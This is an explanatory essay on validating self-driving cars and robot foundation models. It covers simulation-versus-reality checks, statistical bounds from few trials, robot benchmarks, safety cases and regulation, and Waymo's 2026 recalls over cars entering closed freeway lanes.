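Simulations of the most dangerous situations are hard to pair with real tests, because someone would have to stage those situations with an 80,000-pound truck. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes driving a real truck on a track while software inserts simulated road users into its sensor data. The truck's physics and computing delays are real, but the appearance and behaviour of the other road users are still simulated.

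### High correlation with missed failures

A very high correlation can also leave room for errors that matter. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared a simulator with real driving at intersections and found a correlation of 0.995 for the distance to the nearest vehicle. Their published variance implies that the real distances had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. The typical error that remains at this correlation is

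12 × √(1 − 0.995²) = 1.2 metres.

A simulation error that is negligible when the nearest vehicle is 20 metres away can turn a near miss into a crash when that vehicle is 1 metre away.

Failures are so rare that they barely affect the correlation. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 pairs of real and simulated lane closures, with these results:

| | Real car fails | Real car copes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 2 | 18 |
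| Simulated car copes | 18 | 9,962 |

The simulator and the real world agree in 99.6% of closures, and the failure rate is exactly 0.2% in both. If the car's clearance varies by about 10 metres between closures and the simulator is usually within a metre, the correlation between simulated and real clearance is about 0.995, even if the simulator is wrong by 3 metres in all 36 disagreements. Yet the simulator has reproduced only two of the 20 real failures, so a developer who fixed every simulated failure would leave the other 18 unfixed. Those 18 may involve flat cones, which the simulator draws with bright, clean reflective bands.

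An evaluator can test whether the simulator misses real failures by recreating every known one in it. If 29 in a row reappear, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the simulator misses fewer than 10% of failures like these. Running simulated failures on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did, checks for false alarms, which are failures that happen only in simulation. However, known failures are a biased sample because they tend to exclude situations the car hasn't yet encountered.

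### Generative world models

Simulators built from recorded drives work less well when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because no camera captured the view from there. A generative world model instead learns from video to predict what the sensors would receive after each action. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It produces camera images and lidar data, and engineers can control it with driving commands, scene layout or written instructions. It can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same scene.

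Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. These could be valuable tests of whether the car responds sensibly to situations its developers never planned for. But a paired test needs a real event, so the model's accuracy is hardest to check in the situations where it is most useful. Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", but its announcement gives no figure for how closely the simulated and real cars agree. A partial check would be to leave recordings of unusual events out of training and see whether the model can reproduce what happened.

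The evidence for robots is more detailed. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a robot policy and five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into a lunch bag. On 80 familiar combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low.

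They then changed the scenes in four ways, adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across the four changes was 0.86. With only four points, unrelated numbers would correlate at least this well about 7% of the time.

Their other measure, mean maximum rank violation, was 0.06. For each condition, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that condition and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across conditions. Swapping two of the four conditions whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points would give 0.06, so the simulator's order was nearly right. The simulator correctly identified the unfamiliar object as the hardest change. Its videos helped explain why by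 showing the robot reach for a familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with scissors still inside. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and observed the same behaviour. This shows that some failures found in the simulator also happen in the real world, but the researchers don't report what share of them do, or what share of real failures the simulator misses.

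Each generated episode lasted only eight seconds, and people scored the videos. Contact was also difficult to simulate, especially with small objects. Sometimes a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. These errors may partly explain the low predicted success rates.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that predictions also inherit the errors of the person or system judging the videos. It adds that agreement between simulated and real results applies only to the policies and measures tested. A new policy may create conditions in which no one has checked the simulator, so developers need to repeat the paired tests after a policy update even if the simulator hasn't changed.

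### One model as driver, simulator and critic

Waymo uses one foundation model as the basis for its driver, its simulator and its critic, an AI system that looks for poor driving in simulations and road logs. It adapts the model separately to each role and then trains smaller, faster versions. Waymo presents the shared model as a strength, but an error in it could affect all three systems. If the model treats flattened traffic cones as litter, the simulator may rarely place them across a lane, the driver may run over them, and the critic may not flag it, so the simulated results would not reveal the problem.

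Two critics raise versions of this concern in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. Koopman asks, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, says using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris."

Waymo responded to Axios by citing its crash record. Elsewhere, Waymo says that the critic stops the driver from "grading its own homework" and that an independent onboard layer checks each trajectory. The critic is a weak answer to this concern if it has the same origins as the driver. Waymo's better argument is that it also learns from real driving and from feedback from riders and communities, because a crash or a rider's complaint doesn't depend on what the foundation model recognises. Waymo also says that driving without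 a human reveals situations that simulations might "smooth over", which largely concedes its critics' point about relying on simulation alone.

The crash record shows that any blind spots shared by the simulator and the critic have rarely led to serious injuries so far, but it can't rule them out in conditions where the cars have driven little. Waymo could measure the overlap by testing both systems on, say, 100 driving mistakes that people reported independently. Suppose the simulator fails to reproduce ten of them and the critic fails to flag ten. If these errors were unrelated, both systems would miss only about one of the same mistakes. If both missed the same eight, the critic would add little protection against the simulator's errors.

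### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

An evaluator can still use a flawed simulator to estimate average performance through prediction-powered inference, which combines many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. Astronomers can use this method to classify galaxies, correcting many computer-generated labels with a few human ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots.

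Suppose the evaluator runs n scenarios in both worlds, with real results Yᵢ and simulated results fᵢ, and another N in simulation only. The estimate of the real average is

(1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) × Σ fⱼ.

The first part, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error in the paired runs. The second part is the average over the extra simulations. Adding the rectifier to this average cancels the simulator's bias. This works even if the simulator is badly wrong, as long as the scenarios for both parts are random samples from the same distribution.

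For example, if a real car merges successfully at 88 of 100 lane closures on a track, and the simulated car does so in 94 of the 100 matching simulations, the rectifier is 0.88 − 0.94 = −0.06. If the simulated car succeeds in 95% of 10,000 further simulations, the real car's estimated success rate is 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89, or 89%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the paired results disagree. Suppose that in seven closures only the simulated car succeeded and in one only the real car did. The standard error of the combined estimate is then

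√(0.0764/100 + 0.0475/10,000) = 2.8 percentage points,

where 0.0764 is the variance of the paired differences and 0.0475 that of the simulated results. The 100 real runs alone have a standard error of 3.2 points, so the simulations are worth about 37 extra real runs. Running more simulations would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier.

A useless simulator can make this estimate worse than the real runs alone. Luo and colleagues avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight when they correlate poorly with the real ones. With n paired runs, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ, the variance shrinks by a factor of

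1 − ρ² × k/(k + n).

In one intersection example, 138 real runs and 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real runs. For a walking robot, where the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, simulations did not reduce the number of real runs needed.

Badithela and colleagues' savings were smaller, partly because they used stricter intervals that are valid for any number of trials. They tested a robot arm on picking up toy food and other objects, with 60 paired evaluations for each policy. For a policy trained only on a tomato, with up to 700 extra simulations, the correlation was 0.72 and the method needed just over 25% fewer real trials. For a fine-tuned robot foundation model, with more than 2,100 extra simulations, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%.

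When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions for the foundation model, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator evidently distinguished easy starts from hard ones, but did not predict which attempts from the easier positions would fail. A correlation over a whole operational design domain could likewise mainly reflect that empty roads are easier than roadworks, and reveal little about which roadworks are dangerous.

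The method is almost no help with rare failures. If 100 paired runs contain no failures in either world, real failures that the simulator misses could still occur in up to 3% of runs, by the 3/n rule. The 100 real runs alone would give the same limit, and a million clean simulations can't lower it. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean paired runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach deals with average performance and that validation must also measure extreme cases and target known failures.

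### What regulators ask of a simulator

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the regulation takes effect in January 2027 and requires assessors to check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Gaps in one kind of testing can therefore be acceptable if another kind fills them. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, also says that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation, but this does not appear in any of the paragraphs it quotes.

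A parallel set of UN rules covers countries that don't use the same approval system. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London summarises the draft's requirements for simulators. Manufacturers must state each simulator's suitable uses, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimated numerical errors. They must also explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. London works for the simulator company rFpro, which benefits from such requirements.

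The draft sets no minimum accuracy and requires only that the quality of the simulation be proportionate to the risk. London suggests that it sets no minimum because accuracy depends so much on how engineers configure a simulator that simulators are hard to compare. An industry group is working on standard measures. A fixed threshold would also be easy to meet on the wrong measure, since a simulator could score 99.7% on average and still miss most failures.

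With no threshold, much depends on the assessor's judgement. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Under draft wording published by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can request variations on the manufacturer's tests, if the simulator can handle them, to check that the evidence is representative.

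For the closed freeway lane, a manufacturer would have to state which positions of simulated cones its engineers had compared with real ones. If they had compared only upright cones, they would not have shown that the simulator is accurate for cones lying flat, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for track tests with flat cones.

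## Testing robot foundation models with few physical trials

Robots that handle objects are harder to test than cars. A car's task is always to drive somewhere within its operational design domain, but a robot foundation model takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "Put the mug in the sink", so the number of possible tasks is unlimited. Every kitchen also has different mugs, sinks and clutter. Police record road crashes, which gives self-driving cars a baseline, but there is no comparable record of injuries from household tasks. Contact between objects is hard to simulate, so evaluators depend heavily on real trials, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. As a result, a study often has only tens of trials per task.

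### What fifty trials can show

Suppose a robot puts the mug in the sink 50 times without failing. The failure-free calculation used for road miles also works for trials, and here it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

A household robot that failed at 5% of its tasks and did 20 tasks a day would fail about once a day. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000, trials without a failure. At three minutes each, those trials take 150 hours for one task and one version of the policy. Simulated trials can replace some of the real ones, but in Badithela and colleagues' experiments they reduced the number of real trials by only about a quarter at best.

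Most robots fail some trials, so the evaluator usually wants a lower bound on the success rate. The standard method, the Clopper-Pearson bound, finds the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly tighter version, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound. Because of this random number, two laboratories with identical results will report slightly different bounds.

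They tried it on a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With a second red object on the table, the robot succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of 3.5% on its success rate (the Clopper-Pearson bound is 2.8%). With extra objects of other colours, it succeeded in 38 of 50, which gives a lower bound of 64.1%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the second setting but not the first. The effect of such changes is hard to guess. In simulation, changing the colour of the object the robot handled greatly reduced performance on two tasks and hardly affected it on two others.

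These bounds assume that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues warn evaluators not to keep running trials until they have enough successes, and not to let the lighting change as the sun sets. Repeating the same few starting positions can also hide a fault. If a policy fails for one towel position in ten, five randomly chosen positions will all miss the fault 59% of the time, even if the evaluator repeats each position ten times and reports 50 trials.

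### Stopping a comparison early

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Checking the results as they come in and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant raises the false positive rate. If two policies are equally good, running an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches gives about a 19% chance of finding a significant difference between them.

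Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed STEP, a test for comparing two policies that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and a total chance of a false alarm, such as 50 trials of each policy and 5%. STEP spreads the 5% evenly, so each new pair of trials raises the allowed chance of a false alarm by 0.1 percentage points. The test uses only the number of successes each policy has had so far. STEP calculates in advance how likely each possible pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It then marks as many pairs as it can as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm within the amount allowed so far.

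Snyder and colleagues tried it on real robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials of each before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different models | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

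The ranges come from setting the maximum at different values between 50 and 500 trials. Raising the maximum had little downside, so an evaluator who is unsure how large the difference is can safely set it high. By the paper's calculations, a confident answer on the two undecided comparisons would need a maximum of about 500 trials, ten times what most robot studies run.

Differences in rare, dangerous failures are far harder to detect. If one policy breaks something in 1% of trials and another in 2%, a conventional test needs about 1,800 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the second is worse. Stopping early reduces the average number of trials, but it remains far above 50.

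### Choosing what to vary

With so few trials, the choice of test conditions matters a great deal. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 kinds of change, called axes, and groups them by whether they affect what the robot sees, the instruction it receives, the movements it has to make, or some combination of these.

When a robot is told to "put carrot on plate", a different sink colour changes only the image. Rewording the task as "put the orange object on the plate" changes only the instruction. Moving the carrot changes the image and the robot's movements, and "put carrot in sink" changes the instruction and the movements. A heavier carrot changes only the movements, because weight isn't visible in the image.

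The benchmark consists of four basic tasks and 55 altered versions, which cover 13 of the 22 axes (59%). Three models each attempted all 59 conditions five times, for a total of 885 trials. Even five successes out of five leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate in that condition, so the study has to pool its results by axis. It also mostly changes one thing at a time, so it can miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. For example, a robot that can handle a heavy carrot and a moved carrot may still drop a carrot that is both heavy and moved.

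The models performed poorly on most axes. They were mostly bad at following changed instructions, even though each was built around a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

The benchmark also offers some evidence on whether success on one axis predicts success on another. Across models, performance on different image-only axes had an average correlation of 0.84. The average was −0.07 for instruction-only axes and 0.02 between axes in different categories. A model that does relatively well with a new sink colour will therefore probably also do well with a new plate colour, but its performance on a reworded instruction doesn't predict whether it will understand "the orange object". These correlations are rough because they come from so few models. If they hold up, evaluators can run fewer visual tests but have to test each kind of language change separately.

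### Blind trials and shared testing

An operator who knows which policy is running can unintentionally favour it, for example by placing a mug a little closer to the gripper. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) guarded against this in 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. For each starting arrangement, the operator ran every policy in random order without knowing which was which. Before each run, the operator matched the scene to a reference photograph overlaid on the live camera image.

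The study tested whether training a robot on many tasks first makes it better at a particular one. It does, and the advantage was clearer in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, models with this broad training did significantly better than single-task models on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered ones. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see, so the absolute rates show little about how reliable such a robot would be in a home.

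The TRI LBM Team also checked its own scoring by having a separate group review about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. The reviewers disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of the trials they checked. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between rates of 50% and 70%, but they would outnumber rare failures. If 2.3% of verdicts were wrong, 3,000 trials would include about 70 wrong verdicts, while a robot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail about three times. Evaluators who want to support a bound as low as 0.1% would have to check every trial more than once.

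A single laboratory can test robots in only a limited number of settings. *RoboArena* (2025), by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, spread evaluation across seven universities, where evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison, an evaluator ran two unidentified policies one after the other in the same scene, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better. The evaluators made 612 comparisons, covering seven policies.

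To check RoboArena's ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the ranking from all these trials than that of a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The check somewhat favors RoboArena, because its comparisons used the same tasks and scenes as the full ranking and the conventional evaluation did not. The result is still good evidence that a few fixed scenes are a poor basis for ranking general-purpose robots.

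A much larger successor appeared in November 2026. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories, in 41 days. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI systems, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each comparison used a different task, so a policy could look good simply by drawing easy ones. To correct for this, they estimated an ability θ for each policy and a difficulty β for each task, with

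probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

If both policies fail, the estimated difficulty rises, and if both succeed, it falls.

No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening and closing. Success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. Yet after training on 100 demonstrations of each task, the best model, π0.5, succeeded in 93.6% of trials on five tasks with a two-armed robot. On another robot arm, it ranked last of the five vision-language-action models before this extra training and first after it. Success on one set of tasks evidently does not reliably predict success on another, even for the same model and robot.

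The study included 5,699 different tasks, but that number doesn't show how much of the robot's possible work it covered. An estimate of the missing mass would depend on how tasks are grouped into classes, and nobody has yet divided household work into classes within which robots behave alike. The evaluators chose the tasks themselves, so the mix may differ from what customers would ask for.

### Predicting what will break a policy

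Evaluators can run fewer trials by predicting where a policy will fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this without moving the robot. An image generator edits photographs from the robot's normal work, for instance by adding a person beside the table, and a second model discards edits that don't match the request. The method then measures how far each remaining image lies from the training images in the policy's internal representation, and flags those beyond a threshold.

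The threshold depends on the policy's normal success rate. If that rate is 65%, the threshold is chosen to flag 35% of normal images. If it then flags 90% of images with a particular change, the predicted success rate under that change is 10%.

In more than 500 real trials covering two policies and twelve kinds of change, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. If the trials were spread evenly, each combination of policy and change had only about 20, so the measured success rates were uncertain by about 10 points. The average error for the first policy was therefore about as small as these trials could measure.

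Surprisingly, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. When Majumdar and colleagues gave a policy extra training in the three conditions where it was predicted to do worst, its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold in some others for which they had collected no new data.

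An average error of 10 points is good enough for deciding where to test or collect data, but far too large for a claim about rare failures. The method uses only images from the start of a task, so it can't detect that a mug is heavier or slippery, or that the robot makes a mistake halfway through. And if the policy wrongly represents a new object as a familiar one, the method will predict success where the policy is most likely to be wrong.

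Instructions are easier to search than scenes, because a language model can write thousands of them. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) used vision-language models to generate varied instructions that make robots fail, and found that leading models performed poorly on instructions outside the usual benchmarks. All its tests were in simulation, but Gao and colleagues got similar results with reworded instructions on real robots. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) instead varies the robot's surroundings, using a type of algorithm that collects many different failures rather than only the worst one.

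### Task success and physical safety

Success rates are a poor measure of safety because a robot can fail a task without endangering anyone, or complete it in a dangerous way. In one of the TRI LBM Team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot never moved in 89 of 200 attempts. Those attempts were failures but posed no danger. In Google DeepMind's tests, a robot succeeded in closing a laptop but did so with scissors still inside.

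Most of these studies score only how much of the task the robot completed. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, a trial ends when the robot succeeds, runs out of time or reaches a "dangerous/irrecoverable state", and the last two both count as failures. RoboColosseum's operators could stop a run that risked damaging the robot or the objects, and that run scored zero. They abandoned one model's drawer task after a single trial and another's microwave task after nine. The results list both as 0% success with a standard error of zero, and a note mentions the safety stop. The second model also scored 0% at stacking cups after a full 25 trials, so the averages alone don't show whether a model kept failing the task or was stopped for safety.

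RoboArena screens out dangerous policies before its comparisons begin. A trained evaluator runs each new policy in a few scenes, ready to intervene like a test driver in an automated car. This protects the robots, but the published comparisons therefore include only policies that passed.

Evaluators could record contacts, dropped objects, peak forces and interventions separately from success, but the sample would still be small. RoboColosseum's comparisons involved 11,398 runs. If none of them had injured anyone, the 3/n rule would limit the injury rate to about one in 3,800 runs. At that rate, a household robot doing 100 tasks a day could injure someone every 38 days. Measuring force gives more information per trial than counting injuries, but a bound that holds for every force level at once is weaker than a bound for a single level. With 50 trials, the standard formula implies that the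 true share of runs above any given force could be about 17 percentage points higher than the observed share.

Industrial safety standards rely on hazard analysis and protective measures rather than success rates. In 2021, Huck and colleagues described the requirements of ISO 10218, for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work alongside people. Before a robot starts work, someone must analyse the hazards of the whole installation, including what happens when workers make mistakes. Depending on the robot and its use, protective measures can include stopping it when a person enters an area, keeping a distance that depends on its speed, or limiting the force of a collision, with limits that differ by body part. A moving robot is commonly treated as potentially dangerous above 250 millimetres per second.

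Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to a person and then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the arm travels 0.25 metres, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres. The arm must start reacting when the person is at least 0.9 metres away. This calculation does not depend on what the learned policy was doing, so an evaluator can test the sensor and the brakes without testing the policy.

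Such protection is harder to arrange in a kitchen. A robot that stops whenever someone is within a metre can't hand anybody a mug, so it has to rely on low speed and limited force. But a force that is harmless from a blunt gripper may injure someone if the gripper is holding a knife, and no force limit stops a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. The hazard analysis also depends on knowing what the robot will be doing. Huck and colleagues could search for dangerous mistakes by a factory worker because the job had a normal routine to start from, but a household robot that accepts any instruction has no such routine.

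## Combining the evidence in a safety case and revising it after incidents

A car on a freeway has a much narrower job than a household robot, so an evaluator can list the steps the car must take at a closed lane and the evidence for each, which together form the safety case. Closed lanes are a good example because Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into them in 2026.

### An argument for the closed lane

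Suppose the developer claims that the car enters fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed freeway lanes it comes to. The developer first has to justify accepting that rate, because a fleet that comes to 5,000 closures a week could still enter one every two weeks. The argument might then rest on six smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What "covered" means | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list includes every common kind of closure | Checklist based on the operational design domain (ODD) | Every stated condition has a test | Nobody listed flat cones |
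| The car merges in time at every listed kind | Simulated merges with varied speeds, gaps and light | The tests sample the parameters densely | A failure lies between the tested values |
| Unlisted kinds are rare | Missing-mass estimate from the driving log | Most of the probability is in classes already seen | Road crews in a new city work differently |
| No common fault remains | Falsification, checked with planted faults | A determined search found no more failures | The simulator can't vary the feature that matters |
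| An onboard check stops the car if the driving model errs | Proofs and tests of the check | A bound holds for every input in a defined set | The check relies on the same perception |
| Simulated results hold on the road | Paired track tests | None, since this supports the other simulated evidence | Engineers compared only upright cones |

The main claim needs all of these except the onboard check, which matters only if something else goes wrong. If the evaluator is 95% confident in each of the other five, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. If the onboard check has a 90% chance of making up for the error, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to at most 2.5%. But if the error is that the car doesn't recognise flat cones, and the check uses the same perception, that chance stays close to 25%. These percentages are usually only judgements, but writing them down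 shows how quickly small doubts add up.

A similar calculation shows where more work would help. Suppose 99% of closures are of kinds that the developer has tested, and the car enters one in 10,000 of them. It enters one in ten of the rest. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011,

or 11 entries per 10,000 closures. Ten of those 11 are at untested kinds of closure, so another million simulated merges past upright cones could prevent at most one. The developer would do better to look for missing kinds, make the car slow down when it is unsure, or keep it away from closures altogether.

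### Standards and Waymo's own framework

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum crash rate. Much of the standard lists hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider. They can set aside an item that doesn't apply if they explain why.

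UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If cars enter closed lanes more often than a claim allows, that claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument, even if no car has crashed.

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's approach, which sorts hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle and its systems, the way it drives, and the operation of the fleet. Before a release, Waymo predicts the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with what happens on the road. Favarò and colleagues also ask whether the reasoning holds from the main goal downwards, and whether each piece of evidence is reliable enough for the claims it supports. Their 2025 follow-up, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*,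 proposes criteria for approving each software release.

More recently, Waymo has said that this framework combines several quantitative methods with expert judgement and formal oversight. Its AI critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. These accounts explain the process well, but an outsider would need the thresholds and results for a particular release to judge whether the evidence on closed lanes was strong enough.

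UN Regulation 185 will make much of this compulsory in the countries that apply it. In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes through investigations and recalls. States can also require permits for driverless cars, as California does.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

The first entries into roadworks described in the federal filings happened in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. The company's Field Safety Committee began to review the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

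On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems capable of driverless freeway driving.

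Waymo owns the cars, so it could carry out the recall by updating their software. It began the update on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising roadworks, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

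By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". In the three incidents after that update, cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

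California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents the department cited. Three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that these incidents happened after the corrective actions that followed 18 May.

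The Burlingame entries are probably the three that Waymo reported for 9 November, because KQED reported on 17 November that they had happened the previous week. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates them to 5 November.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The second concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

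### A low crash rate with a repeated failure

None of this contradicts Waymo's low crash rate, because the autumn entries caused no collisions and the company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

Even injuries might have been hard to notice in the average crash rate. Suppose one entry in 50 seriously injured someone. The 11 autumn entries, spread over 40 days, would then add an expected 0.22 serious-injury crashes. Waymo drives about 22 million miles in 40 days at its early 2026 pace. Over that distance, average human drivers would have 4.7 such crashes, and Waymo would have about 0.24 based on its record. The fault would nearly double Waymo's total to 0.46, which is still 90% below the human total. Most of the added danger would fall on road workers, who gain little from safer driving elsewhere.

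The filings describe at least 24 entries over the year, 15 of them on just three days. Potter quotes Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", but this clustering suggests they were not. Identical software evidently made the same mistake in several cars at once, and a calculation that treats miles as independent leaves out this kind of shared failure.

The entries also varied. In April the cars passed signs at closed ramps, and in May they drove through gaps between cones. A developer could have turned every Phoenix entry into a test and passed them all without testing a gap between cones. In ISO 21448's terms, closed freeway lanes had become a known hazardous scenario, but Waymo had not yet made them a known safe one.

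The causes that Waymo gave in June also affect what the safety case must claim. A car that recognises the cones but gives more weight to a vehicle braking ahead will pass a test of its perception. The safety case therefore needs separate claims about recognising a closure and about what the car does when avoiding one hazard means driving into another.

Published accounts of the November filing list no entries between 25 June and the end of September. If there were none, those 14 weeks would have looked like good evidence that the June remedy worked. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, since at the rate of October and early November there would have been about 21 entries. Service may have returned gradually, or there may have been more roadworks in the autumn. The cars had also changed, since the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system and the November one includes the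 sixth. Counting the closures that the cars passed correctly would help to tell these explanations apart.

### School buses and flooded roads

Two other recalls followed different paths.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway roadworks, spring | Closed freeway lanes, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of filing | December 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Systems or vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
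| What the car did | Set off again before the bus had finished | Slowed for deep water without stopping | Entered roadworks at speed | Entered coned-off lanes |
| First remedy in the filing | Software update | Restrictions by weather and place | Software update and operational changes | No driverless freeway driving |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

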